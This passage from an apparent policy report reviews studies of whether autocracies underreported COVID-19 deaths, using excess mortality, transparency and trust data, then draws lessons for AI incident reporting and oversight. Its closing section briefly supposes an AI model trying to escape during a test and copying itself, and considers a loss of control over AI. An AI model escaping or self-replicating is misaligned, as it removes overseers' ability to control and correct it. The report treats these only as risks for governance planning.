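Age is the most obvious other difference. Suppose the virus kills 5 percent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 percent of everyone else, and that two countries let the same share of each age group catch it.

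| Share of people over 65 | Deaths per 1,000 infections |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 10.8 |
| 5 percent | 3.5 |

An older country can have three times as many deaths as a younger one even if both governments did equally well. Democracies tend to have older populations, so a simple comparison of deaths is unfair to them.

When Cassan and Van Steenvoort controlled for age, income, hospital beds, geography and other characteristics in daily figures from 137 countries, almost all of the early gap in reported deaths between democracies and autocracies disappeared. The gap that opened about eight months into the pandemic remained, and stricter policies did not explain it either. They attribute this later gap to data manipulation, which they estimate hid about 400,000 deaths, or 13 percent of the total. But they reached that estimate by ruling out other explanations, so it may include the effects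 of factors they did not measure.

Annaka (2021), in *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases*, tested openness more directly, using an existing index that rates governments' willingness to disclose information by how many of their economic and social statistics are missing from World Bank data. Across 108 countries, democracy no longer had a significant link with reported deaths once Annaka controlled for this index and other factors. A country a quarter of the way down the index reported about 36 percent more deaths than a similar country three quarters of the way down. Open governments apparently reported higher death tolls partly because they counted a larger share of deaths.

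This evidence also has weaknesses. The latest transparency scores were from 2010. Annaka also compared countries with similar numbers of confirmed cases, which leaves out how well governments prevented infections. The result is therefore useful mainly for judging whether autocracies' death counts can be taken literally, and is of little help in judging whether autocracies were better at containment.

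### What excess deaths reveal

A government that wants to hide COVID-19 deaths can attribute them to pneumonia or heart disease, but it usually still registers the deaths. Suppose a country that normally has 10,000 deaths a month records 13,000 and attributes 500 to COVID-19. Excess mortality is 3,000, so the official COVID-19 count leaves 2,500 of those deaths unexplained.

A gap between excess deaths and reported COVID-19 deaths doesn't prove lying, because doctors may have lacked tests, or people with heart attacks may have avoided crowded hospitals. Lockdowns nearly eliminated flu for two winters, which lowered excess mortality and could hide some COVID-19 deaths.

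*Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022) compared official COVID-19 deaths with the WHO's estimates of excess deaths from March 2020 to December 2021. The smaller sample covered 93 countries with reported totals of deaths from all causes. The larger sample, of 158 countries, added countries and months that lacked reported totals, for which the WHO used a model to predict them. The analysis controlled for reported infections, age, vaccination, income, the strictness of restrictions and government effectiveness, a measure of state capacity.

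The table shows how monthly deaths per 100,000 people differ between a country that scores 0 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index and an otherwise similar one that scores 1.

| | 93 countries | 158 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Official COVID-19 deaths | 4.5 more | 3.6 more |
| Excess deaths | 10.7 fewer | 5.3 fewer (not significant) |
| Gap between them | 15.1 smaller | 8.9 smaller |

Democracy looks harmful in the official figures but helpful in the data on excess deaths, though the excess-deaths result is weak. In the smaller sample, it is significant only at the 10 percent level, which means chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. In the larger sample, it could easily be due to chance.

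The result for the gap is much stronger because it is significant at the 1 percent level in both samples. No country scores 0 or 1, but the gap still differs by 12.7 deaths per 100,000 each month between the most autocratic and most democratic countries in the smaller sample. Neumayer and Plümper therefore have good evidence that autocracies underreported deaths, but only suggestive evidence that more of their people died.

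The larger sample probably understates the problem. Where a country did not publish its total deaths, the WHO's model used the official COVID-19 count to help predict them, so a government that hid COVID-19 deaths also lowered the estimate of its excess deaths. Turkey, for example, stopped publishing total deaths during the pandemic.

Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Serbia were among the countries that contributed most to the pattern. Neumayer and Plümper don't claim to have proved deliberate fraud in most of them, but they make an exception for Belarus, which never reported more than 11 deaths in a day before August 18, 2021.

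More data on deaths would not solve one problem with their method. A country that tests few people will report few infections. Compared with a democracy that tests more but reports the same number, it will have had more infections, and so will show more excess deaths and a wider gap even if nobody lied. Controlling for government effectiveness reduces this problem but does not remove it.

*Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024), a later study, was more favorable to democracy. Across 80 countries in 2020, before most people could get a vaccine, each extra point on a ten-point democracy index was associated with 222 fewer excess deaths per million people. However, the index measures more than democracy as this report defines it. One of its five parts rates how well the government functions, and another, political culture,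 had the strongest link with fewer excess deaths. Only 10 of the 80 countries were authoritarian, so the result mostly reflects differences between better and worse democracies.

### Trust, geography and missing data

Trust may explain any effect of political culture. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) examined estimated infections in 177 countries up to September 2021, after adjusting for income, altitude, season and population density. Infections were lower in countries where people trusted one another and their government. Neither electoral democracy nor government effectiveness was significantly linked to infections or to the share of infected people who died.

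If trust itself reduces infections, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust between citizens would have prevented about 40 percent of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13 percent. But some of the surveys date from the pandemic, so people may have trusted a government because it handled the virus well. *Trust in Government Actions During the COVID-19 Crisis* mentions a British case study in which official inaction and misinformation turned trust into distrust. Citizens of an autocracy may also be afraid to tell an interviewer that they distrust their rulers.

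Democracy may still have made a difference, even though Bollyky and colleagues found no link. They tested 28 factors, so they set a very strict standard to guard against chance findings, and a moderate effect could have failed to meet it. About 60 percent of the variation in infections remained unexplained. Age accounted for 47 percent of the variation in how deadly an infection was, far more than any factor a government could have changed in 2020.

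Geography helped some of the most successful democracies. New Zealand and Taiwan are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so they could control arrivals in a way that Belgium could not. Rich countries had better hospitals but also more international travelers, who brought the virus early.

Missing data cause a different kind of bias. Many poor countries don't register deaths reliably, and poor countries are more often autocracies. The best studies of excess mortality leave out countries without reliable death records, so the autocracies with better records have to represent all the others.

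The United States ranked first for pandemic preparedness in the 2019 Global Health Security Index. The Independent Panel points out that such rankings bore no relation to how well countries contained the virus, partly because they did not account for political leadership, trust and speed. Ratings of AI safety plans could fail in the same way, since a published plan does not show whether a president or chief executive will follow it.

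### What carries over to AI

The Wuhan warning is the closest parallel to reporting an AI incident. After SARS, China had built a computer system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing. In December 2019 hospitals delayed using it because local officials wanted to approve the reports first. An AI company in China could miss the four-hour deadline for reporting cybersecurity incidents for the same reason, if an engineer needs a manager's permission to report and the manager wants to consult the city government. In the United States the obstacle is more likely to be a contract or a rule about access, as it was for Chu.

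Honest data will be harder to get about AI than about COVID-19. Outsiders could use excess mortality to detect false COVID-19 reports because registry offices were already counting deaths for other purposes. Nobody keeps a similar independent count of dangerous AI test results, so if a developer conceals that a model tried to escape during a test, outsiders have no baseline to check its report against. Protecting people who witness such tests therefore matters more for AI than it did for COVID-19.

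The pandemic also shows that a government can impose drastic measures quickly after being slow to respond to early evidence. China closed a city of 11 million people three days after confirming that the virus was contagious, but by then it had lost more than two weeks. Taiwan acted before anyone had proved that the virus spread between people. If an AI model can copy itself, how soon officials act on uncertain evidence could matter more than how forcefully they act afterwards.

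China's government had almost three years of containment in which to vaccinate and boost old people, but it did not use enough of that time before reopening. A pause in training AI models would likewise achieve little if developers resumed without better ways to control the models. Leaders who have presented a policy as proof of their wisdom are slow to plan for its failure, and officials who might suggest a plan have reason to keep quiet. Chinese leaders could now be in that position over rapid AI adoption, as could an American president who has called fears of AI a hoax.

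Other parts of the COVID-19 experience are a poor guide to AI risk. By March 2020 everyone could see pictures of overcrowded hospitals in Italy, and governments that had hesitated copied one another's lockdowns within days. The virus also came in waves, so a country that failed in the spring could do better in the autumn. In a loss of control over AI, governments might have no such visible evidence of the danger and no second chance to respond.

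Controlling COVID-19 also required millions of people to stay at home, wear masks and accept vaccines, which is why trust mattered and why democracies may have found restrictions harder to enforce. Halting a frontier model that is still on its developer's servers requires the cooperation of one company and perhaps a few cloud providers. The disadvantage that Cepaluni and colleagues found for democracies in enforcing restrictions may therefore be much smaller for AI, and public trust may help much less.

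Above all, COVID-19 differed from AI in that having the virus gave no country an advantage over its rivals. Lockdowns were expensive, but containing the virus did not make a country fall behind militarily. Like its bans on cryptocurrency mining and tutoring, China's success in containing a disease is weak evidence of whether it would give up an AI model it valued.
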